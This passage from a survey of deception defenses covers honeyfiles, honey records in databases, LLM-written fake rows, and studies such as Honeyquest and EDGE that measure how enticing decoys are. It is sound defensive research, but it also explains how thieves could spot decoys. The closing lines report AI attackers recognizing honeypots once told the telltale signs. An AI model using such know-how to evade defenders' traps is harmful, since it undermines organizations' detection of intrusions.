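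File names also need to fit in. Timmer and colleagues describe an earlier system that added "-final", "-updated" or a date to an existing name. This is simple, and one such name looks natural, but a set of decoys that all end in "-final" varies too little. A patented method instead splits real names into words, numbers and separators, then recombines the pieces. For example, it might combine "budget_2023_v2.xlsx" and "travel-2024.xlsx" into "travel_2024_v2.xlsx".

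To measure how well a name blends in, Timmer and colleagues convert it into an embedding, as WE-FORGE does with words. They chose a model that builds embeddings from fragments of words, since file names are full of strings that no dictionary contains. The distance between two names is

distance = 1 − cos θ

where θ is the angle between their embeddings. It is 0 when they point in the same direction and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

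The simple version of the measure takes the distance from the new name to the average of all the names in the folder. This can be misleading, because a name may be close to the overall average without resembling any actual file. The other version sorts the existing names into groups and measures the distance to the nearest group. The researchers give an example of a folder with five data files ("data1.xls" to "data5.xls"), four statistics scripts and three reports:

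| New name | Distance to the nearest group | Distance to the overall average |
|---|---|---|
| data6.xls | 0.060 | 0.120 |
| wedding_invites.xls | 0.173 | 0.207 |

They then tested the simple version on 5,000 folders from GitHub projects. After normalization, the median distance was 0.21 for names that belonged in the folder and 1.0 for names taken from other projects, so the measure can be used to detect a name that is badly out of place. But a random name from an unrelated project is easy to reject, and nobody in this comparison was trying to find a decoy. The score also leaves out dates and sizes, although the researchers count metadata as part of camouflage.

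Timmer and colleagues acknowledge that good camouflage makes a decoy less conspicuous. A thief looking for money may never open "data6.xls". If he opens three of the thirteen files at random, he has a 23 percent chance of opening the decoy, although he will take it if he copies the whole folder. The owner may also open it by mistake, because it looks like one of his own files. The researchers suggest tolerating some accidental openings before raising an alarm, or watching for the decoy in places where it has no innocent reason to be. A law firm, for example, could check outgoing email for fake contracts.

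Their approach assumes a more careful thief than the Columbia studies did, one who wants particular information and would distrust a file called "stolen passwords". Conspicuous decoys are better suited to catching hurried searchers like Ben Salem's masqueraders.

### Copying a real system or generating one

The easiest way to get believable metadata is to copy a real computer. The names, sizes and dates will agree with each other because they came from the same history. But an exact copy gives an intruder the company's real files, which he may recognize if he has seen the original.

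Even with the contents removed, a file name like "Smith-disciplinary-hearing.docx" can reveal private information. To protect privacy, the Microsoft researchers encrypted the file names they recorded and let only automated tools decrypt them to calculate totals. When files without an extension took up an unusual amount of space in 2003, the researchers couldn't investigate because they had promised not to look at the names.

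Rowe avoided most of this problem by taking names from his school's websites, but that left his fake with too many web pages and too few ordinary documents. Copying real data and changing the names, as the Columbia group did for its 2009 honeypots, preserves more realism, but readers could still recognize a person from a job title or an unusual sequence of events.

Generating the whole file system from measured distributions exposes much less. Someone who receives a file system generated by Impressions learns about average folder depths and file sizes, not about a particular employee. However, separate distributions don't capture many of the connections between a file's name, size, date and folder, which are broken in the shuffled example.

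A defender could instead keep the structure of a real system and replace its names and contents. Moving every date back by the same number of whole weeks would preserve the order of events, the working hours and the weekdays. Dates in file names and inside documents would have to move too, and the defender would need to check for public holidays, since a three-week shift could make a company look busy on Christmas Day and closed in early December. Exact file sizes are also a risk, because someone who has a copy of a real document could recognize its size. Changing each size slightly would hide the match, as long as the files' actual sizes agree with the listing.

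## Honey records in databases and customer lists

A honey record is a fake row planted in a database to detect misuse. It can describe a person who doesn't exist. Nobody has a legitimate reason to write to this person, look up her account or send her a bill, so any of these actions can reveal misuse. A fake file only has to fit in with the other files in its folder, but a fake row has to fit a stricter pattern because every row in a table has the same columns and a thief can sort and count the rows with one command.

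Papadimitriou and Garcia-Molina describe an old commercial version of the honey record in *Data Leakage Detection* (2011). A company sells another firm the right to use its mailing list once, and adds a few "trace" records with addresses that the seller owns. If the buyer uses the list again, the seller receives the second mailing too.

Inside an organization, the alarm usually comes from the database. In a 2003 article for Symantec, Spitzner suggested planting a bogus number in a database and raising an alert when it is seen. As with honeyfiles, the monitor has to ignore access by routine software, such as a monthly report that totals sales for all customers, real or fake.

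Defenders plant many honey records so that a snoop is more likely to come across one, according to *Mirage* (2010). Suppose a database has a million rows and 1,000 are fake. An employee who looks at 100 random records has about a 10 percent chance of opening a fake (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰), while someone who copies 5,000 has a 99 percent chance. An employee who looks up only his former wife will never open one. The Kennedy hospital record attracts people browsing for celebrities, but it wouldn't catch this employee either.

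One set of fake records is enough to catch a snoop inside the organization, because the database log shows which user opened a fake row. If the owner gives a list to several outsiders and it later leaks, the log can't identify the source, since all of them had permission to hold the list. To make such a leak traceable, the owner has to put different fakes in each outsider's copy.

### HoneyGen's rules and scores

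A thousand fake people are too many to write by hand. Bercovitch, Renford and colleagues (2011), in *HoneyGen*, a system from Ben-Gurion University in Israel, generated them in three steps:

1. The program examines the real database and extracts rules that its rows obey.
2. It generates an artificial database that follows the same rules.
3. It gives each fake row a likelihood score, based on how similar the row is to the real data.

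In a database of personal profiles, the rules might be that every profile has its own number, nobody under 20 has a doctorate, and every country comes from a fixed list. According to Landsborough, Rowe and Nguyen in *Database Deception using Large Language Models*, a later version from the same group treats such rules as a constraint-satisfaction problem. The program searches for a combination of values that breaks none of the rules, as a person does when filling in a sudoku.

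A fake row can satisfy every rule and still look odd. If 90 percent of the teachers in the database have a degree and 2 percent left school at 16, a fake teacher of either kind is possible, but one with a degree should get a higher score. The defender can then plant only the rows with high scores.

Bercovitch and colleagues tested the rows on human judges, who couldn't tell the high-scoring fakes from real ones, though the result doesn't cover low-scoring fakes. *Behavioral study of users when interacting with active honeytokens* (Shabtai, Bercovitch and colleagues, 2016), a later article from the same group, describes a similar result more cautiously, calling the fakes "difficult for users to distinguish" from real records. The fakes in that experiment were profiles with details such as age, eye color, job title and education, and a judge who has never met the supposed person is unlikely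 to spot a wrong eye color.

Planting only high-scoring fakes also creates a clue that judges who look at rows one at a time would miss. Suppose every fake scores above the median for real rows. A thief who can calculate a similar score could avoid all the fakes by taking only the rows below the median, and he would still get half of the real data. To prevent this, the fakes need the same spread of scores as the real rows, including a few low-scoring ones, such as a teacher who left school at 16.

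### Bankers and fake loans

Shabtai and colleagues then studied whether honey records catch people who misuse data they are allowed to see. Students played bankers who approved loan applications. They earned a commission on each loan they approved, and a larger one if they misused the data by referring the customer to a private lender. Some applications were fakes that promised a large commission.

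The banker's job was to read applications, so only a referral counted as evidence, and the fakes had to remain believable after he read them.

According to the summary in *WiP* by Landsborough and colleagues, the researchers detected all of the misuse, or 100 percent of the loans referred to the private lender, when 20 percent of the applications were fake. A fake can't detect the referral of a real loan, so the figure presumably means that everyone who diverted loans also diverted at least one fake. A reader's blog post about the article, *Honeytokens to detect, prevent, and remediate insider threats* (2016), adds that detection was fairly good with 10 percent fakes but much better with 20, and that only 4 of the 173 participants were "not in some way detected" breaking the rules. Taken literally, this means that 98 percent of the participants cheated, which would leave almost no honest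 bankers to show how often the system raises false alarms. The post may instead mean that four of the cheaters escaped detection.

The 20 percent isn't a general threshold, because detection also depends on how many loans each person diverts. If he chooses k loans at random and a share q of them is fake, the chance of catching him is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

| Loans diverted | Chance of detection with 10% fakes | With 20% fakes |
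|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 67% |
| 10 | 65% | 89% |
| 20 | 88% | 99% |

The chance of catching a banker depends on the share of fakes among the loan applications the banker would want to divert. The fakes promised large commissions, so they probably made up more than 20 percent of the tempting applications. Fewer fakes might work as well if all of them are tempting. A real bank also has years to catch someone. Even if only 1 percent of applications were fake, a banker who diverted 300 would have a 95 percent chance of being caught.

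That matters because, at 20 percent, a bank with 10,000 real applications would need 2,500 fakes, and honest staff would spend a fifth of their time on applicants who don't exist. The bank would also have to stop each fake loan before paying out any money.

The researchers also found, to their surprise, that participants they had warned about monitored fakes in the database behaved no differently from the rest. This suggests that honey records may not deter misuse, but also that an employer could announce them and still catch people. The professional attackers in the Tularosa study did react to a warning, even though they too had nothing of their own at stake. Perhaps the students cared more about the bonus than the risk, since being caught in a game would not get them fired or taken to court. A bank employee could face both, and so has more reason to take the warning seriously.

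### Which recipient leaked the list?

In 2026, the official voter list for Alberta, Canada, which political parties, legislators, candidates and constituency associations all receive, was leaked. The province's elections agency said it was investigating a separatist group, the Centurion Project, for publishing an app that exposed the names and addresses of 2.9 million registered voters (Drinkwater, 2026, *Elections Alberta says 'spoof' website's voter info is all fake*). A proposed class action accuses the provincial government, the elections agency and the Republican Party of Alberta of failing to protect the data (Farrell, 2026, *Lawsuit filed over voter privacy breach affecting almost three million Albertans*). No court has tested the allegations.

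When dozens of organizations hold nearly the same list, its real entries give little indication of which copy leaked. Papadimitriou and Garcia-Molina work out how much the owner can infer, and how much it helps to add fake entries, which they call fake objects. For each recipient, they calculate

Pr(recipient leaked) = 1 − ∏ [1 − (1 − p) / n]

The product covers every leaked record that this recipient had. For each record, n is the number of recipients who had it, and p is the probability that whoever published it got it some other way, such as from a phone book.

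Suppose a company gives customer lists to two firms, Acorn and Birch. Ana and Ben are on both lists, and Carla is only on Acorn's. For each real customer, p is 0.2. If Ana's and Ben's records appear on a website, each record contributes a factor of 1 − 0.8/2, or 0.6, so the probability that each firm leaked its list is 1 − 0.6², or 64 percent. If Carla's record appears too, it contributes a factor of 1 − 0.8, or 0.2, for Acorn only. Acorn's probability rises to 1 − 0.6² × 0.2, or about 93 percent, and Birch's stays at 64 percent.

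Now suppose the company had also invented a customer, Edith, and put her only on Acorn's list. Nobody could have found Edith in a phone book, so p is 0 and her factor is 0:

| Records on the website | Acorn | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben | 64% | 64% |
| Ana, Ben, Carla | 93% | 64% |
| Ana, Ben, Edith | 100% | 64% |

The figures in a row can add up to more than 100 percent because both firms may have leaked. But Birch's figure in the last row is too high. Acorn's copy already explains everything on the website, so there is little reason left to suspect Birch. The formula treats the source of each record as independent of the others, when a leaker normally copies a whole list. With ten shared customers on the website instead of two, it would give Birch a figure of 99 percent. The fake is more useful than the formula here because it points to only one of the two copies.

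Still, Edith identifies the copy and not the culprit. Someone may have stolen it from Acorn, which is a different failing from selling it.

A single fake may also be missing from the leak. If Acorn's 1,000 records include ten fakes and someone publishes a random 100, each fake has a 10 percent chance of appearing. The chance that at least one appears is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Acorn and Birch could also compare their lists and delete every name that isn't on both, which would remove Edith. If there is a third recipient, the owner can guard against this by giving each pair of recipients a fake that the third doesn't have. When Acorn and Birch delete the names they don't share, their shared fake remains and identifies them both.

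Alberta chose a simpler response. Since September, the copies of its voter list that go to political parties have contained only the number of voters in each voting area and municipality (Farrell, 2026, *Alberta changes voter list rules, eyes new legislation after privacy breach*). This prevents another leak of names from those copies, but parties can no longer use them to call voters for campaigning and fundraising.

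### Rows that language models write

The easiest way to make a fake row is to fill each column separately. Traditional generators such as Faker do this, according to *LAKEGEN* (2025), a paper on generating tables for testing search tools. As in the shuffled file listing, each value is believable on its own, but a city may appear beside a zip code from another state. *LAKEGEN* found that even an older language model, text-davinci-003, matched cities to zip codes almost perfectly without being told to. HoneyGen could have learned these matches only for cities already in the database.

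The rows also have to agree with other tables. The database links each order to a customer by customer number. If a fake order lists customer number 4471 and no such customer exists, the order is obviously wrong. *LAKEGEN* handles this by giving the model the numbers already used in one table and requiring it to use them in the other. A fake customer who supposedly joined ten years ago should also have orders, invoices and perhaps a complaint. If she has none, a thief can exclude her by ignoring everyone who has never bought anything. *Benchmarking the Fidelity and Utility of Synthetic Relational Data* (2024) therefore tests generators on linked tables as well as single ones.

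Landsborough and colleagues built a generator of fake database rows specifically for deception. It prompts a language model with the table's design and a few random real rows to produce new ones. The models were small enough to run on one graphics card, so the real rows stayed on local machines. When the program adds fakes to a real table, it also gives every row a new random ID number and updates the links between rows, because otherwise the fakes would stand out by having the highest numbers.

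The test databases accepted at least 95 percent of the rows produced by the best model, Gemma 3, but two of the three accepted fewer than half of the rows from the worst model. Acceptance shows only that a row has the right columns and data types. In a table of reports from American nuclear power plants, the database accepted more than 99 percent of the fakes, but one had a date in 2049 and some had values like 1234567.8. A mined rule that no report comes from the future would have removed the row dated 2049, so HoneyGen's method would be a useful check on a language model's output.

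The researchers published one small example, a table of fifteen employees in which ten are fake. (The other five are also invented, since the company exists only for the test.) The names and jobs look fine, but the phone numbers don't:

| | Last four digits in sequence, such as 1234 or 4321 | Other ending | No number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original employees | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Fake employees | 7 | 0 | 3 |

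Only about one random phone number in 700 ends in such a sequence, but every phone number given to a fake employee does. Two of the fakes are named Emily Chen, and their phone numbers differ only in the area code. A thief who discarded the employees with these sequences would be left with seven, four of them original, which would raise the originals' share from a third to 57 percent.

*Do You Really Need Public Data?* (2025), which also had language models write table rows, points to a likely cause. The earlier rows in a batch influence each new row the model writes, so the rows aren't independent draws. Generating fewer rows at a time might help. It would be simpler to have the model write only the names and jobs, since those have to fit together, and use an ordinary random number generator for the digits.

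Landsborough and colleagues also tested whether language models and people could recognize the fakes. They showed eight models 100 real rows and 100 fake ones from each of two sample databases, one row at a time, and several of the models called nearly everything real. Phi-4, the most skeptical of the better models, recognized 19 percent of the fake grocery orders but also called 14 percent of the real ones fake. Members of the research team recognized 40 percent of the fake orders and called 32 percent of the real ones fake. For both Phi-4 and the team, d′, which measures how well they told fake orders from real ones, is only about 0.2. Inattention alone doesn't explain the team's low score, because they recognized 84 percent of a third set of orders that were deliberately silly, with customers such as a company called "Feeling Euphoric".

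In the other database, a list of musicians, the team recognized only 7 percent of the fakes and rejected 22 percent of the real entries. This is unsurprising because many of the "fake" musicians actually exist.

The researchers conclude that language models are bad at detecting such records, which is true of these small models when they see one row at a time. A thief has the whole table, where the repeated phone numbers are much easier to see. He doesn't need a language model, because a short database query can count the numbers that end in 1234.

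Models may also copy from the examples. For the grocery database, between 5 and 22 percent of the distinct text values in the fake tables also appeared in the original, depending on the model. This matters if the copied value is a customer's home address, but not if it is "London". *Do You Really Need Public Data?* avoids the problem by giving the model a description of the columns and no private rows. The model therefore lacks details specific to the company, such as that most of its customers live in two towns. By contrast, *PHANTOM* (2026) fits fake credentials closely to one organization and gives each a four-part believability score.

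### Checking the person elsewhere

Even if a honey record fits its table perfectly, other records may still reveal that the person it describes doesn't exist. In July 2026, a website imitating Elections Alberta's displayed a list of names, addresses, phone numbers and voter numbers. Drinkwater reported that the agency announced that all of them were bogus. The agency holds the real register, so it didn't have to judge whether the names looked natural. A thief with another copy of a register could compare it with a company's data to find the honey records. The fake nuclear power reports are even easier to check because the real ones are public.

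A defender can also give the fake person a social-network profile. Defenders already use profiles of people who don't exist to attract spammers and more advanced attackers, and Paradise, Cohen and colleagues worked on generating them in *Generation of Automatic and Realistic Artificial Profiles* (2018). A profile would satisfy someone who looks the name up online, but not someone who asks the personnel department.

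An invented person may turn out to be real. There are many Emily Chens in California, and a phone number made up by a language model may belong to someone. If a thief calls it, a stranger gets the call and the defender learns nothing. The American numbers reserved for fiction, which begin 555-01, are safe but easy to recognize. The defender is better off paying for real phone numbers and mailboxes, which also alert the defender when someone contacts the fake customer.

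Fakes can also endanger real people listed in the database. In the example with fifteen employees, one original employee managed five client accounts before the program ran and fifteen afterward. Landsborough and colleagues warn that a criminal who believed a large fake account was real might kidnap its manager for ransom.

### Fake customers in real totals

Honey records also change the organization's own figures. If a company with 10,000 customers adds 100 fakes, its customer count is 1 percent too high. Averages will hardly change if the fakes resemble real customers, but counts for small groups can change a lot. One fake patient with a rare disease could double the number of recorded cases in a town.

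Fake records can mislead anyone who analyses the data, which is an advantage for some purposes. *Mirage* plants fake records of sales and deliveries in a shop whose goods carry radio tags, so that a rival who secretly scans the tags can't work out what is selling. Papadimitriou and Garcia-Molina argue that changing a real patient's medical record could do harm, but adding a fake patient may be acceptable because no doctor will ever treat him. The fake patient would still make a researcher's count of cases wrong.

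Leaving the fakes out of every report requires a list of them. Juels (2013) argues that decoys of all kinds depend on indistinguishability and secrecy. The list puts secrecy at risk, because anyone who can read it can avoid every honey record, however believable. It should therefore be kept on a separate computer, as the honeychecker's numbers are, and the reporting software should receive only corrected totals.

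Even totals corrected to exclude fake records can reveal them. Suppose the database shows three business loans at a bank's smallest branch, but the branch's annual report counts two. Anyone who can see both knows that one of the three is fake. If a second report breaks the loans down by year, they may also learn which one. The bank can prevent this by publishing only totals for large groups, or by including the fakes in its totals and accepting a small error.

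## Attractive bait against credible bait: Honeyquest and honeyfile studies

A honey record can catch a thief who never notices it, because he may copy the whole table. But an intruder usually has to pick a honeyfile out from the other files in a folder, so defenders often give it a tempting name. Yuill and his co-authors used "passwords.txt" as an example in 2004, and *Koney* (2025), a tool for planting decoys in cloud software, still has a "passwords.docx" in its sample configuration. A careful thief may be suspicious of a file that so obviously contains exactly what he wants.

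The chance that an intruder opens a decoy is the product of three probabilities:

Pr(opens) = Pr(notices) × Pr(wants, if he notices) × Pr(doesn't suspect, if he wants)

A more tempting name raises the first two and may lower the third. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Notices it | Wants it | Doesn't suspect a trap | Opens it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| passwords.txt | 95% | 80% | 45% | 34% |
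| vpn-setup-notes.txt | 80% | 60% | 90% | 43% |

Out of 100 intruders, "passwords.txt" attracts 76, but 42 of them suspect a trap and leave it alone, so it catches 34. The duller file attracts only 48 but catches 43. For "passwords.txt" to catch more, over 57 percent of the intruders it attracts would have to believe it is real (0.432 / 0.76). Careless intruders might well do so, and if 90 percent of them did, it would catch 68. The better name therefore depends on who breaks in, and measuring attraction alone can't show which name that is.

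### Forty-seven people mark what they would attack

*Honeyquest* (Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues, 2024) measured both attraction and suspicion with one questionnaire. The questionnaire showed participants what an attacker might see while exploring a web application, such as a list of files, a server's settings, or the headers (lines of technical information) that a server sends with a web page. Participants could mark any line as something they would exploit, mark it as a trap they would avoid, or leave it unmarked.

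Of these 174 screens, 80 were neutral, most of them from real systems. Another 23 showed a weakness, such as an outdated version of the Apache server software, and 71 contained a trap. The researchers tested 25 kinds of trap, 13 of them from earlier studies. The 47 participants were 35 security professionals and 12 members of a team that enters hacking contests. They gave 3,669 answers, typically taking about 19 seconds for each.

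The measure of enticingness is the share of answers in which the participant marked the planted line as something to exploit. A good trap has a high share of these and a low share of trap marks. Adding the two shares gives the proportion of answers that reacted to the trap at all, and dividing the first by the total shows how often a reaction was the one the defender wants:

| Trap | Would exploit | Would avoid | Reacted at all | Reactions that were "exploit" |
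|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable password in a web request | 54% | 36% | 90% | 60% |
| File named passwords.txt | 46% | 49% | 95% | 48% |
| Cookie containing "admin=false" in encoded form | 40% | 15% | 55% | 73% |
| "admin=false" in a web address | 37% | 22% | 59% | 63% |
| File named SPAM_list.pdf | 17% | 21% | 38% | 45% |
| All traps | 37% | 15% | 52% | 71% |

Almost everyone who saw "passwords.txt" reacted to it, but about half of them called it a trap. Participants rarely reacted to a fake web address for writing log messages. At most 14 percent wanted to exploit it, and at most 3 percent thought it was a trap. Kahlhofer and colleagues conclude that bait should be neither too obvious nor too well camouflaged.

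Four other file names drew a higher share of exploit marks than "passwords.txt": "private-key.pem" (66 percent), "backup.tar.gz" (61 percent), "keys.json" (52 percent) and "card3rz_reg_details.html" (51 percent). These differences are uncertain, because "private-key.pem" and "passwords.txt" received only 32 and 41 answers, and some participants answered more than once. The evidence that participants suspected "passwords.txt" is firmer, because 49 percent of answers marked it as a trap, compared with 21 percent for all the planted files together.

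Some of the most attractive lines were not traps. Participants placed 260 exploit marks on folders named ".ssh", which hold login keys, and 151 on files named ".bash_history", which record the commands a user has typed. The folders received at most seven trap marks and the history files none. Many Linux computers have both, so neither looks out of place, and both are good places to hide a fake password. But an alarm on the history file itself would work badly, because the owner's command window reads that file every time it opens.

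### Real things that look fake

Participants wanted to exploit the weaknesses in 44 percent of answers and the traps in 37 percent. The difference is statistically significant, and the researchers take it as a reason to model traps on real weaknesses. But two file names appeared in both groups. Participants wanted to exploit "private-key.pem" in 67 percent of answers when it was a weakness and 66 percent when it was a trap. For "backup.tar.gz", both figures were 61 percent. The overall gap therefore probably comes from which items the researchers put in each group.

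Participants saw only text and couldn't test whether a weakness was real, so large differences between the scores for the same name would have been surprising. Honeyquest can measure how credible a file looks in a listing, but not whether it would still fool someone who opened it.

Odd details in real systems also aroused suspicion. One web server sent the header "I wonder what penguin bacon tastes like", which received 25 trap marks and 7 exploit marks. Another server's joke received 27 trap marks, as many as any planted line. Across all neutral screens, participants saw a trap in 9 percent of their answers. A defender who removes every odd detail from a fake may make it less like a real system.

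### Does a trap distract from a real weakness?

Kahlhofer's group also took screens with a weakness and made copies that contained a trap as well. Participants saw both versions, mixed in with the other screens, which produced 216 pairs of answers:

| | Marked the weakness when there was a trap | Didn't mark it when there was a trap |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the weakness when there was no trap | 59 | 28 |
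| Didn't mark it when there was no trap | 9 | 120 |

Participants wanted to exploit the weakness in 87 answers (59 + 28) without the trap and in 68 (59 + 9) with it, a relative drop of 22 percent. The share of such answers fell from 40 to 31 percent.

Only the pairs in which the answer changed are evidence of an effect. With the trap present, the weakness lost its mark in 28 pairs and gained one in 9. If the trap made no difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this lopsided in the trap's favor would happen about once in 800 experiments (p = 0.0013). This calculation treats the pairs as independent, although they all came from the same 47 people.

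Only two of the experiment's five kinds of trap had a significant effect on their own. A fake API address reduced marks on the weakness by 32 percent, and a fake developer token reduced them by 27 percent. Neither result would remain significant after the usual correction for running five tests, so the evidence for distraction in general is stronger than the evidence for any particular trap.

Familiarity with the screens could also explain this result. Three participants said that many screens looked alike and that they had begun to remember the differences. Someone who sees a familiar screen with one new line may mark the new line, whatever it contains, and ignore the rest. The researchers could have tested this by adding a harmless new line to some copies.

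However, participants could mark as many lines as they liked, so marking the trap didn't stop them from also marking the weakness. A real attacker who spends an hour on a trap has an hour less for everything else, so traps could distract attackers more in practice than they did in the study.

When participants marked several lines to exploit, they marked the trap first 36 percent of the time. Kahlhofer and colleagues compare this with 50 percent and say that participants clearly didn't choose traps first, but 50 percent is the chance rate only for someone who marks two lines. If someone marks a trap and two other lines in random order, the trap comes first a third of the time, so an average of slightly under three marks would explain the result without any preference. The researchers themselves advise against drawing conclusions from the order.

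### From a questionnaire to an attack

Marking a line takes a second and sets off no alarm, but an intruder who opens a file risks being caught, so he may leave alone a file he would mark in a questionnaire. The participants also knew that the questionnaire contained traps, which probably made them more suspicious than most intruders are. Although nobody graded the answers, four said they felt an urge to get them right. Some thought every screen was full of traps and that it was better to mark too much than too little. They averaged 1.8 marks per answer, though fewer than 8 percent of the lines contained a planted trap or weakness.

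The percentages are therefore poor estimates of how often a trap would catch someone, but the ranking of traps may be more reliable. Kahlhofer and colleagues compare three of their file names with an earlier field experiment by Nikiforakis and others, who had put the same names on public file-sharing sites and counted attempts to download them:

| File name | Attempted downloads by real attackers | Would exploit in Honeyquest |
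|---|---|---|
| card3rz_reg_details.html | 22% | 51% |
| customer_list_2010.html | 9% | 43% |
| SPAM_list.pdf | 5% | 17% |

"Carders" are people who trade stolen payment cards. The order is the same for real attackers and in the questionnaire, but three items would match a given order by chance one time in six. The gaps also differ, since real attackers chose the carders' file more than twice as often as the customer list, while the two were close in the questionnaire. Perhaps the participants had no reason not to mark both, while the downloaders were looking for something particular.

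In a more recent experiment, reported in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)*, Beltz, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 61 people with hacking skills spend two days breaking into a simulated small business and stealing its data. The network had 38 virtual computers, and 13 of them formed the only route to the most valuable data. For 41 of the participants, the researchers planted misleading items along that route, including fake administrator accounts, altered commands and decoy files. One example is a file called "passwords_2023.txt", which they expect to appeal because people notice what is familiar.

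Participants who faced these items got less far into the network (p = 0.0495) and aimed a smaller share of their commands at computers on the route (p = 0.003). The second result agrees with Honeyquest's finding about distraction and comes from people carrying out an actual attack. The first result is barely significant. The groups also took part in different months, and the researchers improved the setup after the first round. Because participants faced the items together, these comparisons can't show how much "passwords_2023.txt" contributed, or whether a less obvious name would have worked better.

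*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) cites a large measurement study in which programs scanning Amazon's cloud for exposed storage downloaded and read the contents of decoys with plausible names. A program that copies everything it finds doesn't judge whether files are real, so the most noticeable bait is probably the best against it.

### EDGE: text that is meant to entice

A questionnaire needs people to answer it, which is impractical for a system that writes thousands of honeyfiles. Two groups have therefore tried to calculate how enticing a file's text is.

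Li, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, alter real technical documents by replacing words, much as WE-FORGE does. The program works in four steps:

1. It uses embeddings to sort the words into 5, 15 or 30 clusters of similar meaning.
2. It takes the word at the center of each cluster as a key concept.
3. It finds five words of similar meaning for each concept, leaving out mere variants such as plurals, and makes five altered copies of the document.
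4. It calculates a readability index for each copy and keeps the one with the highest score.

The index in the published example is

0.3 × A + 0.35 × F + 0.35 × G

where A, F and G are three standard readability formulas. Li and colleagues treat a high score as a sign of readable text and better enticement. But the formulas estimate how much schooling a reader needs, so a higher score means harder text. Suppose five copies score 12, 13, 13, 14 and 16. The program keeps the copy with 16, which by these formulas needs about four more years of education than the easiest one. The researchers report that most of their fakes scored higher than the originals, which means that the fakes were harder to read.

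This may do little damage, because a thief who steals patents expects difficult prose. The aim is to blend in, so it would make more sense to keep the copy whose score is closest to the original's. EDGE did fairly well by that standard, as its scores were closer to the originals' than a competing generator's were.

The data were extracts from 50 articles in a medical journal and the abstracts of 100 patents. Students in medicine and computer science read a mixture of originals and fakes and scored each document 1 if they thought it authentic and 0 if not. The fakes averaged 0.503 in one set and 0.528 in the other, and Li and colleagues conclude that the fakes are indistinguishable from the originals. That conclusion doesn't follow without the average score for the real documents. If students had called 80 percent of the real documents authentic, they would have classified about 65 percent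 of a balanced set correctly, well above chance.

The experiment tests believability, although the E in its name stands for "enticing". No intruder took part, and nobody chose which file to open. Li and colleagues count believability and readability as parts of enticement, which is defensible if the thief can preview a text before opening it. But a thief may believe that a report on office parking is real and still have no interest in opening it.

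### Matching a folder's topics

*TSM* (Timmer, Liebowitz and colleagues, 2022) measures something closer to attraction. Its score, topic semantic matching, compares the words in a honeyfile with the main topics of the real documents around it. Ben Salem found that conspicuousness matters more than enticingness, but Timmer and colleagues argue that this finding comes from people browsing a desktop computer. A thief in a large document archive would use a search engine, so the text of the files would determine which ones he finds.

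*Deception for Cyber Defence* (2022) describes an earlier approach that counted the words a honeyfile shares with its neighbors. A count of exact matches treats "tariff" and "duty" as unrelated. To avoid this, the newer score first uses a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to pick 50 words that represent the real documents. It then compares every word u in the honeyfile with every topic word v:

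S(u, v) = (cos θ + 1) / 2

where θ is the angle between the two words' embeddings. S is 1 for identical words and lower for less related ones. The program discards every pair below a threshold, which works best at 0.9. It adds up the remaining values and divides by the total number of pairs.

For example, suppose there are two topic words, "customs" and "duty", and the honeyfile contains "tariff", "import", "office" and "lunch". That makes eight pairs. If S is 0.93 for "tariff" and "duty", 0.91 for "import" and "customs", and below 0.9 for the rest, the score is (0.93 + 0.91) / 8, or 0.23.

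To test the score, Timmer and colleagues collected 1,460 Australian customs notices and 340 academic papers about theater, computer architecture or plants. They generated 498 honeyfiles from this material and another 160 from "Lorem ipsum", the mock Latin used as filler text. Honeyfiles generally scored highest against documents on their own subject, and the mock Latin scored close to zero. Using just the 50 most common words worked about as well as using the topic model.

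The test shows that the score reflects what a file is about, but it involved no intruders, so it can't show that they prefer files with high scores. The researchers said they were preparing a study with human subjects, and *Deception for Cyber Defence* mentions experiments with online participants on both enticement and realism.

The score also doesn't measure whether the text makes sense. In the customs example, a file that contained only the words "customs duty" would score 0.5, more than twice the score of the honeyfile with four words. Two of the researchers' generators swapped words in real documents and produced what the researchers call garbled text. A third used a language model and usually wrote more realistic text, but the pattern of scores was the same for all three. A defender who picked honeyfiles by this score alone could end up with files that a thief finds quickly but easily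 recognizes as fake.

A separate check on credibility would help, though such checks have their own problems. *PHANTOM* reports that its fake credentials hardly differ from template-made ones in syntactic validity (0.876 versus 0.842), and that they differ mainly in how well they fit the organization. This is plausible, but fit is one component of PHANTOM's believability score, and PHANTOM is designed to produce tokens that fit.

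### Before and after the file is open

Ben Salem ranked believability last for catching masqueraders because opening the file has already set off the alarm. That reasoning applies only to what the attacker sees after opening the file. The file's name and any text visible beforehand still have to look real. Li and colleagues assume an attacker who previews documents without opening them. Timmer and colleagues, in their later paper on camouflage, point out that a search engine shows a few words around each match, so those excerpts have to look real too.

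The argument also fails if the alarm depends on what the thief does next, as with a planted password. Some decoys are useful only if the thief believes them. Landsborough and colleagues give the example of a false network map, which wastes an attacker's time only if he tries to follow it.

The opposing view is that a single exposed fake makes the intruder distrust everything else. This does the defender more harm if the intruder recognizes the trap from a name like "passwords.txt", because he is then warned without setting off an alarm. If he opens the file and finds nonsense, the defender has at least been alerted.

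The invented numbers from earlier illustrate the possible damage. Suppose the defender puts both files in the same folder, and an intruder's decision about one doesn't otherwise affect the other. "Passwords.txt" catches 34 of the 100 intruders. Of the other 66, 42 recognize it as a trap, and 24 miss it or aren't interested.

| Effect of recognizing the first trap | Caught by passwords.txt | Caught only by the VPN notes | Total |
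|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 28 | 63 |
| The intruder opens nothing else | 34 | 10 | 45 |

(Each total is one more than the sum of the two figures before it because of rounding.) The VPN notes alone would have caught 43. In the worst case, the obvious bait adds almost nothing to detection, although it scares 42 intruders away from the real files. That may satisfy a defender who mainly wants to protect those files, but not one who wants to know about the break-in.

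The true effect is probably somewhere between the two rows. In the study by Reeves and Ashenden, warned attackers grew suspicious of accounts that hadn't changed, while in the Tularosa experiment warnings didn't make people any better at picking out decoys. An exposed fake is more dangerous if the intruder learns from it a sign that other fakes share. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) adapted Honeyquest's questions for AI attackers. These attackers recognized 19 percent of honeypots unaided and 97 percent once their instructions explained the telltale signs.

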